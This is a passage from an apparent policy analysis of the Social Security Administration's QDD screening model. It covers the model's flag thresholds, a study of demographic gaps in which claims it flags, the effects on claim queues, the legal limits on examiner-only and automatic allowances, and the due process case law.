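By September 2011, the number of unflagged claims in the overlapping range had risen to 9,176. That number overstates the problem because SSA had just introduced a revised model with separate thresholds for SSDI, adult SSI, child SSI and people applying to both programs, so a score high enough for one group could be too low for another. The inspector general compared each claim with the national threshold for its own group and found 1,046 unflagged claims above it and 227 flagged claims below it.

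SSA said the exceptions to the national thresholds were temporary and meant to protect some DDSs from sudden changes in workload. It ended them in December 2011. The inspector general supported the national thresholds because they gave claimants the same opportunity wherever they lived. SSA treats the thresholds as sensitive, so the inspector general's report doesn't disclose them.

Equal workloads were a defensible aim for a screen that only set priority. If a small DDS has only two examiners with experience of urgent cases and the screen sends them 100 claims a week, flagged claims will wait in a queue of their own. Sending the extra claims to examiners in other states might have been better. Once a flag lets a claim skip review, the workload argument mostly disappears, because no examiner has to handle the claim and a wrong allowance costs the federal government the same in every state.

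### Flagging a fixed share of claims

SSA has also set national targets for the share of claims it flags. Koudou and Dely report a target of 3.8% for fiscal 2009, which rose in steps to a permanent 6.5% in fiscal 2015. The actual share was 6.3% that year and exceeded the target in each of the next five years.

A target like this makes the threshold depend on who else applies. Suppose 10,000 people file claims and 650 have at least a 99% chance of allowance. Flagging 6.5% picks out those 650. In a recession, another 5,000 people apply, but only 100 have claims that strong. The target now requires 975 flags, so SSA has to include 225 weaker claims. If applications later fall to 8,000 and 600 are very strong, the target allows only 520 flags and leaves out 80 people whose claims would have been flagged before.

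SSA seems not to have applied its QDD target rigidly. Between fiscal 2015 and 2020, the number of cases fell by 20% but the number flagged fell by only 10%, so the flagged share rose to 7.1%. That makes sense if very sick people kept applying while others stopped.

A priority-only screen needs a limit on the number of flags, because priority has no effect if every claim has it. The agency can flag the strongest and most urgent claims until it has used up its capacity for fast decisions. A target share for automatic allowance has no such justification, because it would require the agency to make a set number of awards without review even if fewer claims met the cost test.

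A heavy workload can still justify lowering a cost-based threshold somewhat. Each skipped review lets examiners start the next claim sooner. If the queue lasts another year and the review would have taken an average amount of work, the claimants further back in the queue save about 365 days of waiting in total. Suppose a day of waiting costs each of them $5, about a tenth of the average daily SSDI payment. The saved time is then worth about $1,800. Adding the $760 cost of the review gives roughly the $2,600 in the table above, which lowers the SSDI threshold from 99.4% to 98.3%.

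Hiring more examiners would be a cheaper way to shorten the queue. At 98.3%, each skipped review lets through an expected $2,900 in wrong payments that an examiner would have stopped. One more examiner decision costs about $760 and shortens the queue by just as much, without any wrong allowances from skipped reviews. But new examiners need training, and Congress has to provide the money. SSA's budget request plans for 12,755 work-years at the DDSs in fiscal 2027, slightly more than in 2026 but fewer than the 13,017 in 2025.

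## Testing which claimants the screen misses

A screen can have high precision and still miss deserving claimants far more often in one group than in another, because precision describes only the flagged claims. To check for this, an agency has to take all the claims the screen should flag, group them by race, sex, age and medical condition, and compare the share it flagged in each group. Abt Associates did this for QDD in the study SSA commissioned and found large gaps.

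### Which claims Abt compared

Abt started with about 5.5 million people who applied between August 2020 and May 2022. Comparing groups' flagging rates across all of them would have been misleading. If one group applies more often with cancer and another with back pain, QDD should flag more of the first group.

Abt limited the comparison to 557,353 claims that SSA allowed quickly at step 3, where an impairment matches or equals a listing. QDD is meant to find these claims, because the claimant clearly qualified and the evidence arrived soon. If QDD didn't flag one of them, it probably missed a good candidate.

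Researchers have used similar reasoning to test software for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient gets it. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), who work for the company Anterior, argue that equal approval rates are the wrong goal because medical criteria legitimately differ between groups. They instead compared the groups' error rates across 7,166 human-reviewed cases, with a margin of five percentage points in either direction.

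Abt's restriction leaves out people like Carl, who qualify at step 5, and everyone whose claim SSA wrongly denied. *Differences in Disability Insurance Allowance Rates*, a Census Bureau working paper, notes that allowance rates vary by race and ethnicity and that the reasons are unclear. Abt's comparison can't show whether some of that variation comes from wrong denials.

The restriction may also hide part of the gap, because a flag itself speeds up the decision. Suppose QDD should flag 100 claims in each of two groups, and half of the claims it misses still get a quick decision:

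| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all decided quickly | 60 | 50 |
| Missed, decided quickly anyway | 20 | 25 |
| Missed, decided too slowly to count | 20 | 25 |
| True flagging rate | 60% | 50% |
| Flagging rate among quick allowances | 75% | 67% |

The true gap is 10 points, but a study of quick allowances would show a gap of about 8 because it leaves out the missed claims that went slowly, and more of those came from Group B.

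### Estimating the gaps

SSA doesn't know the race of many claimants. Its *Equity Action Plan 2023 Update* (2023) says demographic information in its records has declined significantly since 1987. Abt had to infer race partly from people's names and where they lived.

Random mistakes in inferring race make a gap look smaller. If 15% of the people labeled Black are White, and 15% of those labeled White are Black, a true gap of 12 points would be measured as 8.4. But the mistakes may not be random. A Black claimant in a mostly White suburb is more likely to be mislabeled as White, and may also have better access to doctors than other Black claimants. Mislabeling these claimants could make the gap look larger than it is.

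Abt estimated the differences with a linear probability model, a regression that gives the number of percentage points each characteristic adds to or subtracts from the chance of a flag, with the model's other characteristics held constant. For example, a coefficient of −0.10 for Black applicants would mean that QDD flags them 10 points less often than White applicants who are similar on the other characteristics in the model, though the two groups may still differ in ways the model leaves out.

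QDD's flagging rate was 9 to 13 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, and 5 to 9 points lower for Hispanic applicants. Even the low end of the gap for Black applicants is well outside the five-point margin that Selvaraj and colleagues used. The flagging rate was higher for older adults.

The differences between medical conditions were much larger. QDD's flag rate was 41 to 64 percentage points higher for cancer claims than for musculoskeletal (bone, joint and muscle) claims. Cancer claims made up 5% of applications but 38% of quick allowances at step 3. Those shares imply that roughly three-quarters of cancer applicants got a quick allowance at that step, compared with about 7% of everyone else. A model trained on past outcomes will therefore give heavy weight to words associated with cancer.

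Among non-cancer claims, QDD flagged men 29.1 points more often than women. An overall comparison of men and women could easily hide a gap like that. In this invented example, women in the sample are more likely to have cancer:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims involving cancer | 25% | 50% |
| Flagging rate, cancer | 90% | 90% |
| Flagging rate, other conditions | 50% | 21% |
| Overall flagging rate | 60% | 55.5% |

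Women without cancer are less than half as likely to get a flag as men without cancer, but the overall gap between women and men is less than five percentage points. An agency that checked only the overall rates might conclude that the screen treated men and women nearly alike.

### Three possible causes

Abt considered three explanations: access to care, the quality of the application, and a model fitted too closely to cancer. An invented claimant, Elena, shows how they differ. She has a narrowed spinal canal that presses on her nerves, and she can't walk without a walker. Her scans and examinations meet a listing, so SSA allows her claim at step 3. QDD uses only her application and could miss her for several reasons.

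Elena may have had little medical care. If she had no insurance and saw a specialist only after she applied, she couldn't have written "lumbar stenosis" or named an operation on the form, and would have written "back pain," as Carl did. The National Academy of Social Insurance task force cites an analysis finding that Black and Hispanic adults with disabilities were also more likely to lack access to health care and go without care they needed.

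A claimant may also know her diagnosis but leave it out. SSA's equity plan reports that people with limited English often have trouble answering the questions, which can lead to incomplete applications. It also says that 80% of successful online applications for SSI came from smartphones, although the application was hard to use on a phone. Someone typing on a small screen might well describe her illness in two words.

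The third possibility is that Elena fills in the form perfectly but the model gives her words too little weight. Cancer claims supply so many of QDD's easy successes that the model could perform well overall without learning to recognize other severe conditions. This concern is a little broader than overfitting, which usually means that a model has learned peculiarities of its training data that don't hold for new cases.

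In its second phase, Abt looked for explanations in SSA's records and outside data. Limiting the sample to quick allowances partly addresses the question of access, since everyone in it had enough medical evidence for SSA to decide promptly. But some of that evidence may not have existed when the person applied. Separating cancer from other claims shows that QDD's coverage is very uneven, which fits the overfitting explanation but doesn't prove it. "Metastatic pancreatic cancer" indicates severity more clearly than "back pain" does, so even the best possible model would flag more cancer claims if it had only the application.

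Abt therefore couldn't tell how much of each gap came from the model and how much from what claimants had written. The Social Security Administration (SSA) reported that the study was inconclusive about bias, but also that QDD "itself is not the source" of the differences because the process begins with a completed application. That summary is more reassuring than Abt's finding warrants. SSA's reasoning accounts for differences in the applications themselves, but it doesn't rule out that the model scores two equally informative applications differently. SSA also chose to base the screen on application text, so the results depend on how well people describe their illnesses.

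SSA could separate the explanations with three experiments:

- **Access to care:** Compare claimants who had similar insurance and numbers of medical visits before they applied. If the racial gap mostly disappears, access is probably the main cause.
- **Application quality:** Have trained staff rewrite a sample of missed applications, using only what the claimant knew at the time, and score them again. A large rise would show that the original wording was the problem.
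- **Reliance on cancer:** Train a second model without any cancer claims and test it on other conditions. If it finds many allowable claims that QDD misses, the original model has neglected them.

SSA should also compare outcomes for people with the same score. Suppose that, just below the threshold, 85% of claims from Black claimants turn out to be quick allowances, but only 70% of those from White claimants do. The model would then be underrating Black claimants, whatever the reason. If the two rates were equal, scores at that level would be equally reliable for both groups, but the model might still miss more Black claimants because their applications contained less information.

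### Repairs and SSA's response

Abt gave SSA several options for addressing the differences. The best fix depends on the cause. If applications lack detail, SSA could simplify the form, prompt people for diagnoses and treatments, or help them find a representative. If claimants have had little care and have no diagnosis to report, the DDS could arrange an early examination and score the claim again when the results arrive. If the model relies too heavily on cancer, SSA could build a separate model for other conditions. Compassionate Allowances, which uses a list of conditions, already picks up certain cancers, so QDD doesn't need to concentrate on them. Better data on race would show whether the other fixes were working, though it wouldn't close any gap itself.

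SSA doesn't appear to have announced any change to QDD in response to the study, which ended in fiscal 2023. None of the five fiscal 2024 strategies in its equity plan concerns the model. The plan does include a central list to help claimants find representatives and more collection of race and ethnicity data. Both could help, but they are tied to broader goals in the plan. Progress on the data was modest, with the share of online Social Security card applicants who reported their race rising from 46% to 52% in a year.

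The model has probably changed, because the Social Security Administration "routinely refines" QDD to reflect recent applicants, according to its inventory of AI uses. These updates could have narrowed or widened the gaps. Retraining alone won't remove the gaps if the new training data contain the same differences in access and wording.

Outsiders can't check which claimants the screen misses, because SSA's *Public Use Files* break down fast-track cases by state but not by race, sex, age or condition. SSA did the study to support a 2021 executive order on racial equity, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The agency's research page, *Other Research & Analysis*, still lists QDD but no longer lists the study.

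### Does a flag for one person harm another?

One reply is that a screen can help some claimants without hurting others. The task force contrasts disability benefits with hiring for a fixed number of jobs, where choosing one applicant means rejecting another. SSDI and SSI are entitlements, so everyone who meets the criteria has a legal right to them. The task force writes that speeding up one decision "does not necessarily adversely affect another claimant."

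This is correct about the award, but Ruth and Carl still compete for the examiner's time. Her benefits don't come out of his, and a flag on her claim doesn't weaken his as long as the examiner doesn't treat his missing flag as a bad sign.

Suppose a DDS has 1,000 claims waiting and decides 50 a week, so the last claim waits 20 weeks. That is close to the national backlog in early 2026, when the Washington Examiner reported 830,000 pending claims, which would take about 19 weeks to clear at the fiscal 2025 pace. Suppose QDD flags 70 of the 1,000 claims, spread evenly through the queue, and the DDS moves them to the front.

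Carl is 500th in the queue, so at 50 claims a week he would have waited 10 weeks. About 35 of the flagged claims were already ahead of him, so moving them up doesn't change his wait. The other 35 were behind him and now go first, which adds 0.7 weeks, or about five days.

The delay shrinks if the flag also reduces the work on each flagged claim, perhaps because the examiner can skip a step. The table shows how the wait changes for unflagged claims at different places in the queue:

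| Place in the queue | Flagged claims take the usual time | Half the time | A quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 weeks longer | 0.6 longer | 0.2 longer |
| 500 | 0.7 longer | No change | 0.4 shorter |
| 900 | 0.1 longer | 0.6 shorter | 0.9 shorter |

Carl breaks even if the flag halves the work. People near the front of the queue can still lose, because almost all the flagged claims come from behind them. People near the back gain from nearly all the time saved. But the flag itself has to save the time. If Ruth's claim would have taken half the usual time anyway, moving it forward doesn't free any staff time.

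A calculation that reorders the queue only once also understates the delay from a permanent screen. Suppose 50 new claims arrive every week and QDD flags 7% of them. While Carl waits, these new flagged claims keep moving ahead of him and take up 3.5 of the 50 weekly decisions. If the screen saves no work, he waits about 11.5 weeks instead of 10, and every other unflagged claimant also waits about 1.5 weeks longer.

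A delay of five to eleven days is reasonable if it helps people like Ruth, but it is harder to defend if some groups are delayed more because the screen misses them. The task force cites a study of medical scheduling software that made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others, though they had every right to an appointment.

If the screen misses someone like Elena, she could plausibly wait about five weeks longer, judging by the gap between flagged and unflagged claims in QDD's pilot. The larger harm is that an equally disabled person got benefits sooner because QDD recognized the words on his form. Her right to benefits doesn't answer that complaint.

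### Moving saved time to harder files

The task force accepts that an entitlement isn't enough, and says that fairness becomes a concern when hard cases are left to "languish for many months or years." It proposes that staff spend the time saved by automation on people with incomplete files and on complex claims, such as some involving mental health. It also wants AI to identify incomplete files and suggest what evidence would help. That might mean requesting a scan early for Elena and asking Carl's doctor how long he can stand.

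A screen that only reorders claims frees no time for other work. If the flag halves the work on 70 claims, the DDS can use the time saved either to make 35 more ordinary decisions or to give 70 thin files 50% more time than usual. If it chooses the thin files and they are spread evenly through the original queue, the extra work on those ahead of Carl makes him wait about 0.35 weeks longer than he would have without the screen. Without that extra work, his wait would be the same as without the screen.

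That may still be worthwhile. The extra work on each thin file delays every claim behind it by about 0.07 days. With an average of 465 unflagged claims behind each one, the 70 files add roughly 2,300 days of waiting. A claimant who wins at the first decision instead of before a judge avoids a reconsideration and a hearing, which together took an average of 525 days in fiscal 2025. The extra work would therefore save more waiting than it adds if five of the 70 claimants were correctly allowed at the first decision when they would otherwise have had to go to a hearing. It could also help people who would never have appealed.

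The remedy depends on SSA keeping the staff. When the task force released its report, the National Academy of Social Insurance warned SSA against cutting staff on the assumption that AI could make up for the lost staff. The report also calls it premature to assume that AI will raise productivity. Staffing can easily affect the queue more than a screen does. NOSSCR's *SSA's OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025) describes a 21% fall in DDS productivity between fiscal 2019 and 2023, which coincided with the loss of examiners and other key staff. In the example, a fall of that size would cut the DDS from 50 decisions a week to about 40, and Carl would wait almost 2.7 weeks longer.

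In a July 2026 letter, *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*, SSA's chief of disability adjudication reported that examiners were clearing 13% more cases a week (Ortis, 2026). He also reported that more than 150,000 cases had been expedited since 2025 under a policy that gives examiners more authority to decide claims. Ortis doesn't say whether any of the time saved went to incomplete or complex files. Moving medical reviews of existing beneficiaries out of the DDSs also freed staff time, but SSA directed it to initial claims and reconsiderations in general. Examiners judged by the number of cases they clear have good reason to spend that time on easy files unless SSA reserves some of it for difficult ones.

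## Deciding who may sign a favorable decision

The law normally requires a doctor's review before a DDS allows or denies a claim. The 150,000 expedited cases that Ortis reported came from a temporary policy that lets an examiner allow some claims without a medical consultant. Moving Ruth's claim up the queue does not remove the doctor's review. A screen that removes the consultant is legal only under an exception, and automatic allowance would need new law.

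### What the law requires now

Section 221(h) of the Social Security Act is the main obstacle to skipping the consultant. The text, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations*, bars the agency from making an initial determination until it has made "every reasonable effort" to have a qualified doctor complete the medical part of the review. The doctor must also complete any assessment of residual functional capacity.

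The rule used to be much narrower. Notes in the U.S. Code preserve the wording that Congress replaced in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015:

| | Before November 2016 | Since November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Denials only | Allowances and denials |
| Evidence of a mental impairment | Psychiatrist or psychologist | Psychiatrist or psychologist |
| Evidence of a physical impairment | No requirement | Physician |
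| Strength of the duty | Every reasonable effort | Every reasonable effort |

An examiner acting alone could have allowed Ruth's claim, and even denied Carl's, under the statute's old wording. Both decisions now require a physician.

Section 221 does not mention disability examiners. Their role comes from the regulations of the Social Security Administration (SSA), whose *Making disability determinations* lists who may decide a claim at a DDS. Usually a consultant and an examiner decide as a team, but an examiner may decide alone if there is no medical evidence to evaluate and the claimant refuses, without good reason, to attend an examination. Until December 28, 2018, when the clause expired, an examiner could also act alone to allow a claim that came through QDD or Compassionate Allowances.

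SSA's QDD rule still allows DDSs to certify a decision without the consultant's signature, although the clause that gave examiners sole authority has lapsed. Regulations can't override the statute, so SSA can no longer skip seeking a doctor's review just because a claim has a QDD flag.

### When examiners decided alone

In 1995, the Social Security Administration issued rules for testing changes to the disability process, including a "single decisionmaker" who would decide a claim without a consultant's signature. According to the agency's *Modifications to the Disability Determination Procedures* (2016), 19 states and Guam eventually took part. Their examiners could allow or deny most initial claims alone. Ten of the states also tested letting claimants skip reconsideration and go straight to a hearing.

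The original QDD rule, preserved in a web archive of the Social Security Administration's regulations, was stricter and required a consultant to verify that the medical evidence was sufficient. In 2010, SSA let examiners in every state approve QDD and Compassionate Allowance claims without a consultant, except claims from children applying for SSI. It explained in the Federal Register that consultants could then spend more time on complex cases. It also cited two years of quality reviews, in which states with single decisionmakers were at least as accurate as the others.

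That comparison is weaker than it sounds. It covers whole states, including claims that a doctor had reviewed, because the old version of section 221(h) still applied to denials involving mental impairments. States that joined the test may also have had better examiners to begin with, and SSA was evaluating its own program.

Accuracy rates also don't show whether examiners allow more claims when they work alone, and the 2010 rule gives no allowance rates. Suppose two states each decide 1,000 similar claims, and the first wrongly denies 40 while the second wrongly allows 40. Both states are 96% accurate, but the second allows 80 more claims.

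A former medical consultant objected to the 2010 rule. He expected quality to slip without a pilot's controls, and he thought it "unbalanced" to let examiners allow claims alone but not deny them, because this implied that only denials deserved a doctor's attention. SSA replied that his experience was almost 20 years old, and that 20 state agencies had since decided tens of thousands of cases without the problems he described. It also said the rule covered only claims it was very likely to allow anyway. This reply is persuasive for ALS, but it depends on the right claims being flagged.

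The practice ended because Congress required it, not because it was evaluated poorly. In its 2016 notice, SSA said that the 2015 amendment required it to stop the single-decisionmaker test. In another notice, it gave the same amendment as its reason for phasing out the QDD exception. Neither notice reports a rise in errors. Both practices continued until December 2018, two years after the amendment took effect, because, according to SSA, it needed time to restore the use of consultants everywhere.

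### The 2025 emergency message

Examiners regained part of this authority on January 17, 2025. The Social Security Administration's *Temporary Instructions*, emergency message EM-25009, created Disability Examiner Decisional Authority for two years. It cites a backlog of more than 1.12 million initial claims and a shortage of consultants to review them.

The authority doesn't depend on a QDD flag. It covers adults whose physical impairments alone justify a fully favorable decision on an initial claim. That includes many people whom no screen would flag:

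| Claim | Can a qualified examiner allow it alone? |
|---|---|
| Ruth, with ALS | Yes, because her illness meets a listing |
| Carl, with worn discs and numb feet | Yes, if his physical limits are enough at step 5 |
| Carl, after a denial, at reconsideration | No, because the authority covers only initial claims |
| An adult whose unlisted disease is as severe as a listed one | No, because a consultant must judge whether it equals a listing |
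| A man whose only impairment is bipolar disorder | No, because the allowance must rest on physical impairments |
| A child applying for SSI | No |
| An adult who became disabled later than the earliest date SSA can consider | No, because the decision is only partly favorable |

Including Carl goes well beyond the 2010 rule, which generally required an examiner to consult a doctor before a step 5 allowance to confirm that the impairments didn't equal a listing. The message lets the examiner complete and sign the assessment of what Carl can still do, which is the most debatable part of his claim.

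To qualify, an examiner needs training, at least 12 months of deciding adult initial claims, a record of accurate medical assessments and a supervisor's approval. States can ask for more. A year isn't long to learn to judge residual functional capacity, but a much higher minimum might leave some offices with few people who qualify. In October 2023, Russell (2023) told a House committee that attrition at the DDSs was the highest in 20 years.

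The policy also makes it more convenient for the examiner to allow a claim than to question it. An examiner who decides that Carl qualifies can close the case immediately, but one who has doubts must send it to a consultant and wait. When examiners are under pressure to clear the backlog, this favors allowances in close cases. It will correct some wrong denials and produce some wrong allowances.

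### Does the message conflict with the statute?

Some anonymous commenters on Social Security News' *Disability Examiners Getting Authority To Issue Allowances Without Medical Consultant Input* (2025) called the policy illegal under section 221(h). Others, who said they had worked as single decisionmakers, defended it. The disagreement is about what "every reasonable effort" means.

SSA reads the duty as one to recruit consultants. Before using the authority, a state must show that within the past 18 months it took the available steps to raise consultants' pay, advertised in at least two places and recruited in at least two other ways. It must also have offered flexible working arrangements and asked its current consultants to recruit their peers. After that, qualified examiners can decide eligible claims alone. The law's wording supports SSA's reading, because Congress required an effort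 to get a consultant's signature but didn't require the signature in every case. If there aren't enough doctors, requiring one every time would leave people like Ruth waiting for a review that would almost certainly confirm the examiner's view.

The statute refers to "any case" with evidence of an impairment, which suggests a more individual duty. On that reading, SSA must try to get a physician for Carl's file, and a job advertisement posted last year isn't enough. Under the message, a state may also use the authority even if its recruitment succeeds, on the understanding that its spare consultants can help other states. That is hard to defend as a response to a shortage in Carl's state, although it could still ease a national shortage.

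Under the Social Security Administration (SSA) regulation *Reasonable efforts to obtain review by a physician, psychiatrist, and psychologist*, a state that can't find enough doctors asks SSA for help, and SSA tries to supply them from federal resources. If a psychiatrist or psychologist still isn't available for a mental claim, another physician reviews it. The regulation provides no substitute reviewer for a physical claim, and it does not list the examiner as a substitute for either kind of claim.

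SSA has also read similar language more strictly before. The Act requires "reasonable efforts" to have a suitable specialist evaluate a child's SSI claim. In its 2010 rule, SSA took this to mean that a consultant must take part in every such decision by a DDS. In 2016, it concluded that the 2015 amendment required it to end the single-decisionmaker test. The shortage of doctors may justify a different result in 2025, but the statute had not changed since 2016.

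Claims that involve both physical and mental impairments raise a separate problem. Suppose Carl also has depression. If his back and feet are enough to win, then according to the message, the examiner should stop developing the claim without asking a psychologist to review the depression. This saves the time of gathering evidence that can't change the result. But the statute calls for an effort to involve a psychiatrist or psychologist whenever the evidence indicates a mental impairment, and it makes no exception for claims that succeed on other grounds.

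Another difficulty is that the current list in the regulations doesn't let an examiner decide an ordinary physical claim alone. The Social Security Administration's old rule authorizing single-decisionmaker tests is still in place and might allow it, since that rule applies despite other regulations, but the emergency message doesn't cite it.

The text strongly supports the objection, though the phrase "every reasonable effort" gives SSA a real counterargument. A court may never settle the question, because a claimant who has won has little reason to challenge a missing signature.

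### What the authority has produced

The authority ends on January 16, 2027, unless SSA extends it. The 150,000 cases that Ortis reported amount to roughly 4% of all initial decisions over the first year and a half, and perhaps a tenth of the allowances. Average waits fell over about the same period, but examiners were also clearing more cases a week, so the fall doesn't show how much time the authority saved.

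Ortis gives no error rate for these cases. SSA could calculate one from its federal reviews, because examiners leave the consultant's signature box blank and write the name of the authority on the decision form. Comparing these cases with similar claims that a consultant signed would provide much better evidence than the comparison of whole states in 2010.

### Federal review before payment

Section 221(c) requires SSA to review at least half of the DDSs' SSDI allowances before acting on them. A companion provision covers adult SSI claims. Federal reviewers can reverse an allowance or change the date the disability began.

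The law also requires SSA to select, as far as feasible, the allowances most likely to be wrong. This makes sense when reviewers have limited time, but it is a poor check on a screen because it tends to miss mistaken flags, which are claims that look strong but aren't. Suppose the DDSs allow 1,000 claims, 200 of them flagged, and SSA reviews the 500 that look weakest. If SSA selects claims using much the same information as the classifier, it could leave out all 200 flagged claims and still meet the 50% requirement.

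SSA could fix this by adding a random sample of flagged claims to the reviews it already does.

The main check on wrong allowances would also need new wording to cover automatic allowances, which would be the least supervised decisions. Section 221(c) requires reviews of determinations "made by State agencies." If SSA's own software issued an award, no state agency would have made the determination, so the 50% requirement would arguably not apply.

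### The case for and against automatic allowance

An automatic allowance takes nothing from the claimant, so it raises few of the due process concerns that come with a denial. Ruth would have no reason to demand that a person read her file before SSA pays her. Under SSA's *Updated Instructions and Reminders for Expedited Development and Processing of Priority Cases*, staff can already start SSI presumptive payments if the evidence shows "a high degree of probability" that the claimant is disabled. SSA's QDD regulation uses the same phrase to describe the claims it selects. A flag could prompt staff to consider a presumptive payment under the present rules, as long as the evidence, and not just the score, supported the payment.

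But when SSA wrongly allows a claim, nobody appeals on the public's behalf the way Denise could have appealed her denial. The trust fund or the taxpayer pays for the award unless SSA finds the mistake itself. Without the examiner and the consultant, SSA loses the two people most likely to find it.

A claimant can be underpaid even when the claim is allowed. Under section 221(a), a determination includes the date the disability began, which affects back pay. If the software chose a date six months too late, a claimant with an average SSDI payment could lose up to $9,800. An automatic allowance would therefore be safe for the claimant only if it accepted the earliest date SSA could consider. The emergency message takes this approach by excluding claims with a later date, and in 2010 SSA refused to let examiners issue partly favorable decisions on their own.

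A mistaken allowance can also hurt the claimant later. Suppose the screen allows Paul's claim automatically, based on the report in which his doctor overstated his limits. SSA must review most beneficiaries at least every three years unless their disability is permanent, though it can waive that schedule. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, SSA plans 600,000 medical reviews (Social Security Administration, 2026). By the time it reviews Paul's case, he may have let his work skills lapse and taken on rent that he can't pay without the benefit.

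If SSA ends Paul's benefits from then on, he loses his income. If it instead finds grounds to reopen the original award and decides that he was never disabled, he owes back three years of average payments, about $59,000. SSA can waive an overpayment when the person wasn't at fault and can't afford to repay it, but Paul would have to apply for the waiver because of a mistake he may not have known about.

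Automatic allowances could also be harder to review. SSA generally needs evidence that a beneficiary's condition has improved before it can end benefits, and it measures the improvement against the last favorable decision. An examiner's file records what Paul could lift and how long he could stand. With only a score of 0.99, a later reviewer would have to reconstruct his condition from old medical notes. Any automatic award should at least preserve the medical evidence and identify the findings that satisfied the legal test.

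These objections are weakest for illnesses like Ruth's, where later improvement is unlikely, but a person can also decide those claims fastest.

### What would have to change

The legal changes grow with the number of people that the flag removes from the decision:

| Use of the flag | Statute | Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-only | No change | No change |
| Reduced-review | Exempt flagged allowances from section 221(h), or rely on SSA's disputed reading | Restore the clause that expired in 2018, or write a new one |
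| Automatic allowance | Exempt the awards from section 221(h) and extend section 221(c) to cover them; also change section 221(a) if SSA issues them itself | Allow a determination that no examiner or consultant makes |

Both kinds of exemption would need a separate change for children's SSI claims, because of the specialist requirement. QDD flags children more often than adults, so a screen that excluded children would lose much of its value.

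Section 221(a) gives the decision to the state agency in every state that has chosen to make disability determinations. SSA can take over that work if the state gives it up, or if SSA finds after a hearing that the state is substantially failing at it. SSA can't simply remove the easy claims and allow them with a federal computer. Each DDS could perhaps run the software and certify the results as its own, but that would still require the exemption from section 221(h).

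Congress could instead remove the examiner from flagged claims and have a physician alone confirm that the records meet a listing and sign the allowance. Since the statute calls for a physician and doesn't mention an examiner, SSA could probably permit this by changing only its regulations. It would not ease the shortage of consultants that led to the emergency message, though a consultant could confirm Ruth's diagnosis much faster than they could assess Carl.

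SSA has limited authority to test automatic allowance on real SSDI claims before adopting it. Its authority to run SSDI demonstration projects expired at the end of 2022, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report, and those projects were meant to test rules that encourage work. SSA has permanent authority for SSI demonstrations, and a wrong allowance costs far less in SSI, so a limited trial there would be easier to justify if that authority covers automatic allowance. A silent trial in either program would need no exemption, because people would still make every decision.

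## Why claims that are not flagged need a human decision

A classifier scores every claim, but SSA doesn't deny the lowest-scoring ones without anyone reading them. An agency with a long backlog might want to, but section 221(h) of the Social Security Act is an obstacle. The National Academy of Social Insurance task force would make it a principle that AI should never be "the ultimate authority upon which to deny benefits." The Constitution supports that principle only in part, and the better reasons for it come from how little a low score shows about a disabled person.

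### What the Supreme Court has required

The Constitution bars the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, which mostly means fair procedures. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments in New York City. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified would consult a supervisor, who sent the recipient a letter with the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped, and a full hearing came only afterward.

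The Court found nothing wrong with the letter, but it ruled that recipients needed a hearing before the payments stopped. They had to be allowed to speak to the decision maker, present evidence and question witnesses. The decision maker had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence, and give reasons. The Court explained that many recipients couldn't write well enough to make their case on paper, and that a written statement can't respond to whatever turns out to concern the decision maker. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, and that many of them could never pay the money back.

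A year later, the Court considered a disability claim in *Richardson v. Perales*, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) reprints in *SSR 71-53c* (1971). Pedro Perales was a 34-year-old truck driver in San Antonio who had hurt his back lifting something at work. His own doctor, who had seen him more than 30 times, testified that he was totally and permanently disabled. SSA relied on written reports from specialists who had examined him and found little wrong, including one who thought he was exaggerating. None of them testified.

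The Court held that the doctors' reports could support a denial. The doctors had examined Perales in person, worked independently in different specialties and reached consistent findings. Perales could read the reports before the hearing, and he could have subpoenaed the doctors but didn't. Three justices dissented. Justice Douglas was especially troubled that SSA had also used a medical adviser who had never examined Perales.

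A low score has none of the features that made the Court trust those reports. Nobody examines the claimant to produce it, and the claimant can't cross-examine it, although a lawyer could perhaps question the people who built the model. An appeals court once refused to let even a doctor's report support a denial by itself when the doctor had only read the file, calling the report "hearsay based on hearsay" (*Browne v. Richardson*, Mass Legal Services). Later rulings have given such reports more weight, and the DDSs' own consultants usually don't meet the claimant. But a consultant reading a file can notice what is missing and ask for it.

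Courts still use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) reprinted in *SSR 76-23c* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and a back strain. In 1972, the state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that his disability seemed to have ended. He could see the file and reply in writing, and he did reply. When SSA stopped his benefits anyway, he sued, arguing that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing first.

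The Court weighed three factors:

1. What the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that disability insurance doesn't depend on financial need and that he would get back pay if he won a later hearing. It also reasoned that most decisions were based on "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports," so talking to the decision maker would help less than in a welfare dispute, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. Supporters of Eldridge pointed out that people who appealed past reconsideration won as often as 58.6% of the time, but the Court gave this figure limited weight because claimants could add new evidence on appeal.

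*Heckler v. Campbell*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 83-46c* (1983), comes closest to the question of automation. Carmen Campbell was a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back. A judge found that she could still do light work, then applied SSA's medical-vocational guidelines, a published table that combines physical ability, age, education and work experience. The table directed a finding of "not disabled" for her combination. An appeals court ruled that SSA had to identify particular jobs she could do.

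The Supreme Court disagreed. SSA could decide once, by regulation, whether certain kinds of jobs exist in the national economy, because the answer is the same for every claimant. But it had to determine from the evidence what Campbell herself could still do, and she was free to show that the table didn't fit her.

The guidelines work much like a computer program, taking in four facts about the claimant and returning an answer. But SSA published them, so anyone can look up the result, and a person determines the four facts first. A score skips that step and estimates what Carl can do from what happened to other people who wrote similar words.

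### Whether applicants have the same rights

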